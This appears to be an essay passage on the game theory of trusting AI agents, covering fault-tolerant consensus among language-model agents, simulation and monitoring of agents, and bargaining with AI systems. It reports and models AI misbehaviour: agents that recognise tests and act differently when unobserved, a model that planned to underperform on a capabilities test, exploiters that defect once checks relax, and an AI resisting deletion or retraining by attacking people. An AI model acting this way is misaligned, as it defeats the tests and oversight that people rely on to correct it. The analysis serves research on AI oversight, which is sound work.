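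In the stag hunt, these two kinds of protection conflict. If both players hunt stag, each gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, so neither can gain by deviating, alone or together. But if one hunts hare instead, the other's payoff drops to 0, so the equilibrium isn't 1-immune. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare is 1-immune. It isn't 2-resilient, though, because the pair would do better by switching to stag together. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that many games have no equilibrium with more protection than an ordinary Nash equilibrium gives.

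Abraham and colleagues show when a group can have such protection without relying on a trusted outsider. Suppose a mediator could produce a (*k*, *t*)-robust outcome by hearing from each player privately and advising each of them. If *n* is greater than 3(*k* + *t*), the players can achieve the same outcome by sending private messages to each other, even if nobody knows anyone else's payoffs. With ten players, one of whom may behave arbitrarily, this leaves room for two colluders. If the players know the payoffs and have a way to punish deviators, *n* only has to exceed 2*k* + 3*t*, which leaves room for three. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, neither bound can be improved in general without cryptography. In this example, not knowing anyone's goals reduces the number of colluders the group can withstand by one, which is a surprisingly small loss.

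Unexpected goals can also be benign. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, a selfish user had no reason to share anything, and Abraham and colleagues cite a finding that almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing. Yet the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. If a design tolerates arbitrary players, its designers don't need to know whether an odd participant wants to harm the system or help it.

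### The price of malice

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) measures how much harm a few malicious participants can do to a selfish group. Its measure, the price of malice, is the selfish players' losses in the worst equilibrium with *b* malicious participants, divided by their losses in the worst equilibrium when everyone is selfish. A price of 1 means the malicious participants make no difference, and a price of 3 means they triple the losses.

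Their example is a network of computers arranged in a grid. Each owner can install anti-virus software at a cost of 1 or risk losing *L* to an infection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer connected to it. In a network of *n* computers, an unprotected owner in a connected cluster of *k* therefore expects to lose *L* × *k*/*n*. The malicious owners claim to have installed the software but haven't.

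Suppose every second column of a 10 by 10 grid has the software, and *L* = 10. Each unprotected column is a cluster of 10, so each owner in it expects to lose 10 × 10/100 = 1, exactly what the software costs, and has no reason to change. If one computer in a protected column is secretly unprotected, it joins the columns on either side into a cluster of 21, and the expected loss rises to 2.1. Four such computers, one in each protected column that lies between two unprotected ones, create a cluster of 54 and raise the expected loss to 5.4.

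When the selfish players don't know that anyone is malicious, the price of malice grows roughly as 1 + *b*²/*L* until it levels off at around *L*. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that two malicious players, by repeatedly switching their protection on and off, can always stop this game from reaching an equilibrium.

### When faults come together

All these guarantees need a limit on the number of faults, which is easy to justify if participants fail independently. A group of ten can tolerate three faults. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that exactly four fail is 210 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁶, or about 0.000002. Larger numbers of failures add almost nothing, so the group exceeds its limit about twice in a million cases.

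Now suppose four of the ten are copies of one language model, and whatever makes one copy fail makes them all fail. Each participant still fails 1 per cent of the time, but the chance of four failures at once is also about 1 per cent, roughly 5,000 times higher than before. Testing the participants one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Adding participants doesn't help if the mix stays the same. A group of 100 can tolerate 33 faults, but if 40 members are copies of one model that fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of exceeding the limit is still at least 1 per cent. The risk depends on how many seats each model holds. If five models, each failing independently 1 per cent of the time, hold two of the ten seats each, the group can survive the failure of any one model. Two or more models fail together about once in a thousand cases. That is a tenth of the risk when one model holds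 four seats, but still about 500 times the risk with ten independent participants.

Agents built on different models may also fail together by copying each other. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in *Science Advances* in which AI agents reached consensus by adopting the popular opinion without outside prompting. Two follow-up preprints suggest that this tendency can also lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. This is a serious problem for majority rules, because a few faulty agents that appear to be a majority could win over agents that would have answered correctly alone, violating the 3*f* + 1 limit's assumption that loyal participants stay loyal.

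### Language models that have to agree

Loyal generals also have to follow the agreed method exactly, which language models often fail to do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers. They exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, and the game ended early if two thirds of them voted to stop. A run counted as a success if all honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it.

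Of 600 runs without a faulty agent, only 41.6 per cent succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. The success rate also fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number of faulty agents, and even one made the success rate collapse. The faulty agents mostly kept the group from finishing and rarely tricked the others into a bad agreement. They had this effect although they could not tell different agents different things, which a traitorous general can do.

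*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar danger in groups where a leader proposes each answer. Several faulty leaders in a row can cause long delays, and a majority vote may approve a poor answer from an honest leader. It proposes having other agents score the answers and combining the scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Faulty scorers can't move this point far as long as most scorers are honest.

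Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested an even simpler remedy from the classical theory, which is to remove the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before the honest agents see them. If at most *f* agents are faulty, every remaining proposal lies within the range of the honest ones. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, had to agree on a number between 0 and 50 while faulty agents tried to prevent agreement. Without this filter, the honest agents often failed, even when there were few enough faulty agents for a reliable method to exist. In one test, Anand and Pappas set the filter for six faults regardless of how many agents were faulty, and ran each combination ten times.

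| Faulty agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter set for six faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75 per cent. The faulty agents also didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Both experiments used small models, much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the failure rates are probably a poor guide to the best current agents. The improvement from the filter is more informative, because it came from a fixed rule outside the models.

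A filter for numbers doesn't work directly on plans or arguments, which have no highest and lowest values. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to ordinary language by having each agent judge how confident it is in the messages it receives, discard some and refine its own answer. The paper deals only with tasks that have objectively checkable answers, which excludes deciding whether to trust a newcomer.

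### What caution gives up

Critics of this view object that most AI agents may be harmless, and that people who always prepare for the worst lose the gains from cooperating with them. The extreme case is a maximin player, who chooses the move with the best worst-case outcome. In the stag hunt, hunting stag yields 4 if the other hunter does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3, so a maximin player hunts hare. It does so even if the other hunter is an AI agent with a 99 per cent chance of hunting stag, when hunting stag would yield 3.96 on average. No evidence about the agent can change this choice, and two maximin players will hunt hare every time they play.

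The loss can be much larger in a repeated game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 0.9 chance of another round, a maximin player choosing between reciprocating and always defecting will always defect. Compared with reciprocating, this gets it 1 unit more against an agent that always defects, but 16 units less against a conditional cooperator.

Berdoz and colleagues found that suspicion also made language models perform worse. In runs without any malicious agents, prompts mentioning that such agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent and doubled the time it took to agree.

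Defenders can reply that they assume only that at most *f* participants are arbitrary, and design the rules so that the others can still cooperate. Suppose ten hunters need only seven to bring down a stag, and each who takes part in a successful hunt gets 4. If at most three are unreliable and the other seven follow the plan, hunting stag is worth 4 even in the worst case, so a maximin player will join in. Because there are three hunters to spare, no one has to trust any particular other hunter, as each must when there are only two. The filter experiment also suggests that overestimating the number of faults need not do much harm.

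Fear may even leave the group better off than if everyone were merely selfish. Moscibroda and colleagues considered owners who know how many others are malicious but not which ones, and who minimise their own worst-case cost. These owners overestimate their risk and are more willing to install the software, which also protects their neighbours. The proof limits the gain to a factor of about 27 but doesn't guarantee any gain. It also matters that the cautious move in this game benefits other people, whereas hunting hare, the cautious move in the stag hunt, benefits nobody else.

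When a mistake would be disastrous, even a player who trusted its probabilities would need to be almost certain of its partner before cooperating. A maximin player therefore gives up very little by being cautious, and it doesn't have to defend an estimate that nobody could check.

It is harder to justify the limit *f*. To claim that at most three of ten participants are faulty is to make an assumption about them, like a prior over types but less detailed. Defenders can make the limit more believable by controlling who joins, as Aiyer and colleagues do, and by restricting how many seats one model or principal may hold. But a list with automatic sign-up, like AIR-L, could hardly enforce such a limit. And when one person deals with one agent, such as a maintainer reviewing an agent's code, there is no honest majority to rely on. The maintainer has to forgo the possible gains or put resources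 into checking what the agent does.

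## The view that agents should be checked: simulation before, monitoring after

On this view, people should base their trust in an AI agent on checks made before and after they interact with it. Anyone who has the agent's program can run a copy beforehand to see what it would do, which game theorists call simulation. For example, a software maintainer could in principle reject a copy's code a thousand times and count how often it responds by writing an angry blog post. People can also spend resources to check afterwards what the agent actually did, which is called monitoring. Nobody can inspect a human partner this thoroughly, and it makes little sense to treat software as if it were equally closed to inspection.

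Checking avoids some of the difficulties with hidden types and worst cases. Someone who knows what an agent will do needs no list of its possible goals and no prior over them. Running a copy also doesn't damage the relationship with the original, whereas defecting to test a grim player does. People who check can also work with the agents that pass, instead of guarding against all of them. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that an AI agent's source code determines what it does, so others can reliably predict its behaviour in certain cases. People mostly disagree about how common those cases are.

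### Alice, Bobble and a 7,000-dollar simulation

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice has 100,000 dollars in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns 50,000 dollars, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take the whole 150,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

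| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the assistant defects. Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 20 per cent. But whenever Alice trusts, Bobble earns 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating, so it has no reason to keep *q* that low. In every equilibrium, Alice walks out and both get nothing.

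Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the source code that Alice can pay a programmer 7,000 dollars to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out exactly what it will do. Alice then trusts the assistant if it cooperates in the sandbox and walks out if it doesn't. Reliable cooperation still isn't an equilibrium. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the 7,000 dollars and trust blindly, and then Bobble would do better by defecting. So both sides have to randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

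Simulating is worth 25(1 − *q*) − 7 to Alice, because she always pays the programmer but never loses her savings. It is exactly as good as blind trust when

25(1 − *q*) − 7 = 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q*,

which gives *q* = 7/100. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By defecting, it earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she trusts blindly with probability *t*, Bobble is indifferent when 150*t* = 25, so *t* = 1/6. Bobble therefore defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates 5/6 of the time. On average Alice gains 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 thousand dollars and Bobble gains 25 thousand, where both would otherwise have had nothing. Alice loses her savings only when she trusts a defecting assistant blindly, which happens in 0.07 × 1/6, or about 1.2 per cent, of cases.

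Simulation makes this deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice expects Bobble to defect more than 72 per cent of the time, 25(1 − *q*) is less than 7, so even simulating isn't worth the money. She walks out without simulating, and Bobble gains nothing by defecting less. A subsidy that more than covered the cost of simulation would remove this bad equilibrium, since Alice would always simulate. But in the 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues point out that she would be tempted to simulate carelessly and keep some of the subsidy.

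Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. Suppose the price drops from 7,000 to 1,000 dollars. Bobble now defects only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to 23,750 dollars. She still simulates 5/6 of the time, because this probability depends only on Bobble's payoffs of 25 and 150, which haven't changed. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version. Except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium can jump, changing the price of simulation affects only how the simulated player behaves. In Alice's case, simulation stops being worthwhile at 20,000 dollars.

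Cheaper tools for checking AI agents could therefore improve the agents' behaviour without more checks. To check less often, one has to reduce what the other side can gain by defecting. If Bobble could earn only 50 by defecting, Alice would need to simulate only half the time. Limiting how much money the assistant can move would reduce the gain in this way.

### When simulation makes things worse

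Kovařík and colleagues study a broad class of trust games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. They prove that simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if running it lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. But they also describe games in which simulation does harm.

In one game, two people can start a business together that is worth 100 to each. The second partner then puts their share into an account with a four-letter password. If the first partner guesses the password, they gain another 100, but if they guess wrong, they go to prison. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk, so the two go into business. But if the first partner can easily simulate the second, the first can learn the password and steal the money. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the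 business, which leaves both with nothing. AI agents that hold their principals' passwords, bids or trade secrets have the same reason to avoid partners who can run copies of them.

Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it, as the following game shows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Being able to simulate another player can hurt the player who simulates. In one two-player game, Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the row player can simulate the column player for free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player chooses Right. The row player sees this and can do no better than Up, so the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 2. An AI agent that lets others read its program can commit itself to a demand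 in the same way. In a purely competitive game, however, simulation can only help the player who simulates.

### Agents that act at random

Alice's programmer could find out exactly what the assistant would do. But if an agent uses randomness that nobody else can predict, as agents built on language models may, simulating it shows only how likely each action is.

The 2024 paper studies this case with slightly different payoffs. Alice and the robot's owner, Bob, each get 20 if she trusts the robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulation shows Alice how likely the robot is to cooperate, and it reduces her payoff by 2. If Bob replaced a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, Alice would still trust it after seeing that figure. By the same reasoning, he can lower the probability to 5/6, where trusting the robot is worth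 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0 to Alice. Simulating would then leave her with −2, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she walks out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees the other player's move before it acts.

The deal becomes possible again if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. Suppose that under partial trust, each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, while defection costs Alice $25,000 and earns Bob $25,000. Alice prefers partial trust to full trust if the robot cooperates less than 75/85, or 88.2 per cent, of the time. Her switch to partial trust would cost Bob money, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. In one equilibrium, Bob uses the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and otherwise uses one that always defects. Alice simulates the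 robot about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200. A software project could do something similar by accepting an agent's code into a copy of the project that looks like the real one.

Unpredictable randomness also has an advantage. If the business partner in the earlier example uses it to pick the password, a simulation can't reveal the password, so the business can go ahead.

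### Agents that recognise a test

All these results assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, or can't act on the difference. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) illustrates the importance of this assumption with a user who simulates an AI agent once before giving it control of some assets. Suppose that investing the assets honestly is worth 1 to the agent and stealing them is worth 3, but that stealing in the simulation leaves it with 0. If the agent can't tell which situation it is in, it has to steal with the same probability *p* in both. Its expected payoff is then (1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*), which reaches its maximum of 9/8 at *p* = 1/4. An agent that can tell the difference invests honestly in the simulation, steals in reality and gets 3.

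If the user simulates the first agent twice, the agent's expected payoff becomes (1 − *p*)²(1 + 2*p*), which is highest at *p* = 0, so one extra simulation is enough to make it completely honest. However, an agent that always recognises simulations is unaffected by them, no matter how many the user runs.

Most real agents can probably tell simulations from reality some of the time. Suppose the agent judges correctly with probability *a* whether a situation is real, independently each time, and steals only when it thinks it is. For honesty to be its best policy, the user needs at least 2*a*/(1 − *a*) simulations. That is 18 if the agent is right 90 per cent of the time and 198 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. Testing can therefore still work when the agent recognises simulations imperfectly, but it takes more of them. However, the calculation fails if all the tests share a flaw that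 gives them away, because the agent's mistakes are then no longer independent.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply similar reasoning to safety tests. A company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it if it never writes insecure code. People will then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code after release. The first row of the table shows their example of a naive argument for safety, which assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases regardless of the circumstances. The middle row assumes that a misaligned assistant chooses its own rate to produce as much insecure code as possible, which leads it to misbehave about once in a thousand cases.

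| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned | Insecure outputs after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Chooses its rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |

In the last row, passing a thousand tests tells the company nothing, as in any pooling equilibrium.

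For years, people have built products that recognise tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, switched to a low-emission mode when they detected an emissions test. This ability can also arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues describe, researchers tried to keep digital organisms from evolving to replicate quickly by measuring their replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others.

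Language models had started to recognise tests by 2025. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 was given documentation stating that a high score on biology questions would prevent its deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that "this seems like a test of ethical behavior" and submitted the correct ones. It apparently behaved well because it had recognised the test, so its answers are weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Kovařík and colleagues also cite production models that correctly identified evaluations, although models did not score particularly well on benchmarks for this ability at the time. They expected the ability to improve steadily, and those models are now more than a year old.

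The assumption behind the simulation games was therefore already false for some models some of the time, and it is a poor assumption about the most capable agents today. A clean simulation result is still informative about simple agents, and about other agents if the tester has good evidence that they can't recognise the test. Testers can make tests more realistic, but this may lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and honeypots, decoy machines that antivirus companies set up to catch them.

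A tester also needs a copy of the right agent. Bobble could give Alice fake source code or change the real code after she has checked it. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was free to edit its own personality file, so a copy made on Monday might have behaved differently from the agent running on Friday. The AIR-L subscribers knew that Velvet Vale was an AI, but they had no access to its software and so had no copy to test.

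### Programs that read each other

Only Alice can simulate in the trust game. But in program equilibrium, an idea that Kovařík and colleagues credit to Tennenholtz (2004) among others, each player submits a program that plays on its behalf, and the programs can read each other. Suppose the game is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even without repeated play or altruism.

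The arrangement is fragile, because an extra space in one program makes both defect. Programs can instead simulate each other, but then the first program simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. One solution is for each program to cooperate without simulating with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its move. The chain of simulations then almost certainly ends, and two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects gets a payoff of 5 against such a program only 1 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.04.

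This works between two programs whose source code is fully disclosed to each other. People can't submit source code, so when a person deals with an AI agent, only the person can simulate the other. The theory also usually assumes that reading the other program takes no time or computation, which is unrealistic for a large language model.

### Trust as checking less often

Unlike simulation, monitoring examines what the agent did in the real interaction, so an agent can't pass by behaving well in a test and badly afterwards. But monitoring detects a defection only after it has happened, and checking everything takes a lot of resources. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) model trust as checking a partner less often to save some of those resources.

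The players meet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Checking what the partner did lowers a player's payoff by 0.25. Tit-for-tat takes this loss in every round because it has to see the partner's move to copy it.

A trusting cooperator starts out like tit-for-tat. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it checks with a probability of 25 per cent in each round and otherwise cooperates without checking. If it finds a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. An exploiter also starts out like tit-for-tat, but always defects once it has earned this trust. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals until they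 relax their oversight.

Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds. Against a conditional cooperator, tit-for-tat earns 50 units and loses 12.5 to checks, which leaves 37.5. The trusting cooperator also earns 50, but it loses only 0.75 to checks in the first three rounds and an average of 47 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.94 after that, which leaves 46.3. Trusting a reliable partner puts it almost 9 units ahead of tit-for-tat.

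Against an exploiter, the trusting cooperator earns 2.25 in the first three rounds. It then has a 25 per cent chance of checking in each round, so it cooperates for four rounds on average before it notices that the other player is defecting, and loses 4. Both players defect in the remaining 43 rounds, but the trusting cooperator now checks every time and loses another 10.75. Its total is 2.25 − 4 − 10.75 = −12.5. Most of the loss comes from still checking a partner it no longer trusts. A player who defected from then on without checking would end up with −1.75.

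Tit-for-tat gets −10.5 against the exploiter, only 2 more than the trusting cooperator gets. A player who always defects gets 2 against either partner, all of it in the first round, because both partners then stop cooperating. The trusting cooperator therefore does better than the player who always defects as long as fewer than about 75 per cent of its partners are exploiters.

The best checking rate depends on how much the exploiter gains before discovery. In the table, each rate applies after the first three rounds.

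| Chance of a check in each round | Cost of checking an honest partner | Average rounds of exploitation | Exploiter's earnings in the last 47 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 4% | 1.2 | 21 | 43 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 31 | 61 |

By continuing to cooperate, the exploiter could have earned about 47 in those rounds. Exploitation therefore earns more than cooperation only if the other player checks less than about 3.5 per cent of the time, or once every 29 rounds. A little checking is enough to deter a partner that wants to maximise its total payoff over the whole relationship, but it does much less against an agent that needs to defect only once. Even with a 25 per cent checking rate, a single defection goes unnoticed three times out of four, and if it empties a bank account, finding out later may not help.

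### Which strategies spread

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players to see which strategies would become common. Players tended to copy those who earned more and occasionally tried something new. They could use five strategies: the trusting cooperator, the exploiter, tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. The trusting cooperator was the most common when a check cost up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did equally well if checking was free but declined quickly as the cost rose, and always defecting became dominant when checking was very expensive. Adding the trusting cooperator and the exploiter increased cooperation even when a check cost about as much as cooperating did.

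The stakes and length of the game also matter. In games of about 20 rounds with very low stakes, checks took up too much of what cooperation brought in, and constant defection was most common. Trusting cooperators did best at medium stakes. When the stakes were a thousand times higher than the standard ones, exploiters dominated and trusting cooperators almost disappeared. Trusting cooperators stayed common at high stakes only if the game was long enough to make up for the initial losses.

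However, the players in this model can't check more often when the stakes are higher, as a sensible person would. People might let an agent sort their holiday photos unsupervised but still check every payment it makes. The model also gives exploiters an unrealistic advantage, because they know exactly when the other player starts to trust them.

Han and colleagues also varied how often the trusting cooperator checks. Unless checks were free, this strategy did best at an intermediate rate, because checking too often wastes money and checking too rarely attracts exploiters. When checks were cheap but players still made very few of them, exploiters spread at the expense of careless cooperators, and the trust-based strategies led to less cooperation than tit-for-tat alone would have.

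Perret and colleagues extended the model to other games. Trust increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was high. In the stag hunt, it made little difference when nobody made mistakes, because players who always cooperate do well once cooperation is established and lose nothing to checking. When players occasionally made mistakes, trust helped there too. An accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players can set off many rounds of retaliation, but a trusting player often doesn't notice the mistake and keeps cooperating. This tolerance suits interactions with AI agents that are unreliable but not hostile. However, the model assumes that a player who loses trust never regains it, so a mistake does more harm when it is noticed.

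These are predictions about what would succeed, and there is less evidence about what people do. Perret and colleagues mention a trust-game experiment in which people monitored their partners less when the information cost money, and less in later rounds.

### Language models as checkers

Some language models also check a reliable partner less often. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put three copies of a model in a survival game with a scripted bot. The team had to assemble a four-part password, and each player could pay a coin to check a teammate's part. A player who submitted a wrong password died. If nobody submitted one, a random player died. Chen compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games.

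When the bot was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash went only from 6.2 to 5.7. When the bot was reliable for three games and then failed twice, Opus went back up to 2.5 checks a game. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the bot, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team.

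Two failures in a row caused much more lasting suspicion than two failures far apart. An unreliable partner could exploit this by spacing out its defections. Chen ran only five sequences of games per model with the reliable bot and ten for each pattern of failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. Chen concludes that checking as much as possible isn't a safe policy. This conclusion follows for a game that kills players for hesitating, but it follows much less clearly for a maintainer who can leave an agent's code unmerged for a month.

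### When many people share the checking

An AI product usually has many users, and each benefits when others check it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, and developers who decide whether to make it safe. In the main example, a developer earns 4 in each of ten rounds in which a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs the developer 0.5 a round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1.

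A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who never check, but averages only 0.39 from users who do, because they leave after the first round. If every user adopts at first, safety is more profitable when at least 11 per cent of them check. This minority protects the users who don't check, even though the penalty is only a fifth of the cost of safety.

But each of these users could save money by leaving the checking to others. When checks were cheap, enough users in the simulations kept checking that all developers ended up making safe products. When a check cost 0.5, users stopped checking because products were safe, developers then made less safe products, users started checking again, and the cycle repeated. When a check cost 1, developers made unsafe products and users stopped using the technology.

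Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires affordable checks and a penalty larger than the cost of safety. With a penalty above 0.5, developers would prefer safety even if every user trusted them blindly. However, the penalty applies automatically in the model whenever someone adopts an unsafe product, which assumes that somebody else has already checked it.

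## The view that AI agents are parties to bargain with

If an AI agent already expects its developer to delete or retrain it, no fine or ban can make its prospects much worse. Some researchers would therefore offer AI agents terms that serve their goals better than conflict would. People wouldn't have to share or approve of those goals, just as a buyer doesn't have to share a seller's goals.

### Why both sides attack

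*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It considers future AI systems of roughly human ability, which people couldn't reliably control but which would still run a serious risk by attacking people. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by only 40 per cent, the developer has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system has good reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once the developer has deleted or retrained it. Courts, police and governments would back the developer, so the system would be in conflict with far more people than the developer's staff.

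In this model, each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting an AI down counts as one.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI's payoff is listed first. This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by 1,000, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein concede that humans and AIs might instead face a stag hunt or some other game, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is plausible and the hardest to escape.

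A law against deleting AI systems would be only a limited safeguard against conflict. Suppose that under such a law an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit its work get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. Both preferences can hold only if there is more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could keep the peace. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would go on obeying a law that only takes value away from them.

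### What trade would change

Trade creates value rather than just transferring it. Salib and Goldstein give a sale without enforcement the same payoffs as the earlier prisoner's dilemma, 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the buyer is tempted not to pay and the seller not to deliver. If a court can make whoever breaks the contract pay damages, each side gets 2 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it, so both keep it. AI systems could then, for example, design vaccines in return for computing power.

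Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. Property rights would keep others from taking what the systems earn. Corporations already have all three rights. A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But small contracts are enforceable, and an attack would end all future trade. At 3 units per trade, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 units from a successful attack.

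Discounting can make attack more attractive than any number of future trades. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But if each trade leads to another with probability *d*, the expected total is 3/(1 − *d*), which must exceed 5,000 for trade to compete with attack in their example. That requires *d* to be above 99.94 per cent, although more valuable trades would lower that threshold. Salib and Goldstein do acknowledge that peace also requires an open-ended relationship, because a known last trade would bring back the temptation to attack.

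They also call cooperation the dominant strategy in the new game, which is too strong. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium, and contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side in total, and the other side either attacks at once or never does. Trading is then better if the chance of peace is above one in six. If trade is worth only 5,100, the chance has to be above 91 per cent, and people who don't know the AI's goals would find it hard to be that confident.

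Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from trade among humans, whose needs and fears were much alike.

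### Why bargaining fails

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war, since war destroys things they could have divided. In his bargaining model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Suppose an AI would win a conflict with probability *p*, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The AI expects *p* − 0.1 from fighting and the human side expects 1 − *p* − 0.1, a total of only 0.8. Both sides therefore do better by agreeing to give the AI any share between *p* − 0.1 and *p* + 0.1. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes the result as splitting the prize roughly in proportion to military strength.

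Rational sides fight only if something prevents such a deal. Fearon considered three obstacles: private information, promises that one side can't credibly make, and a prize that nobody can divide.

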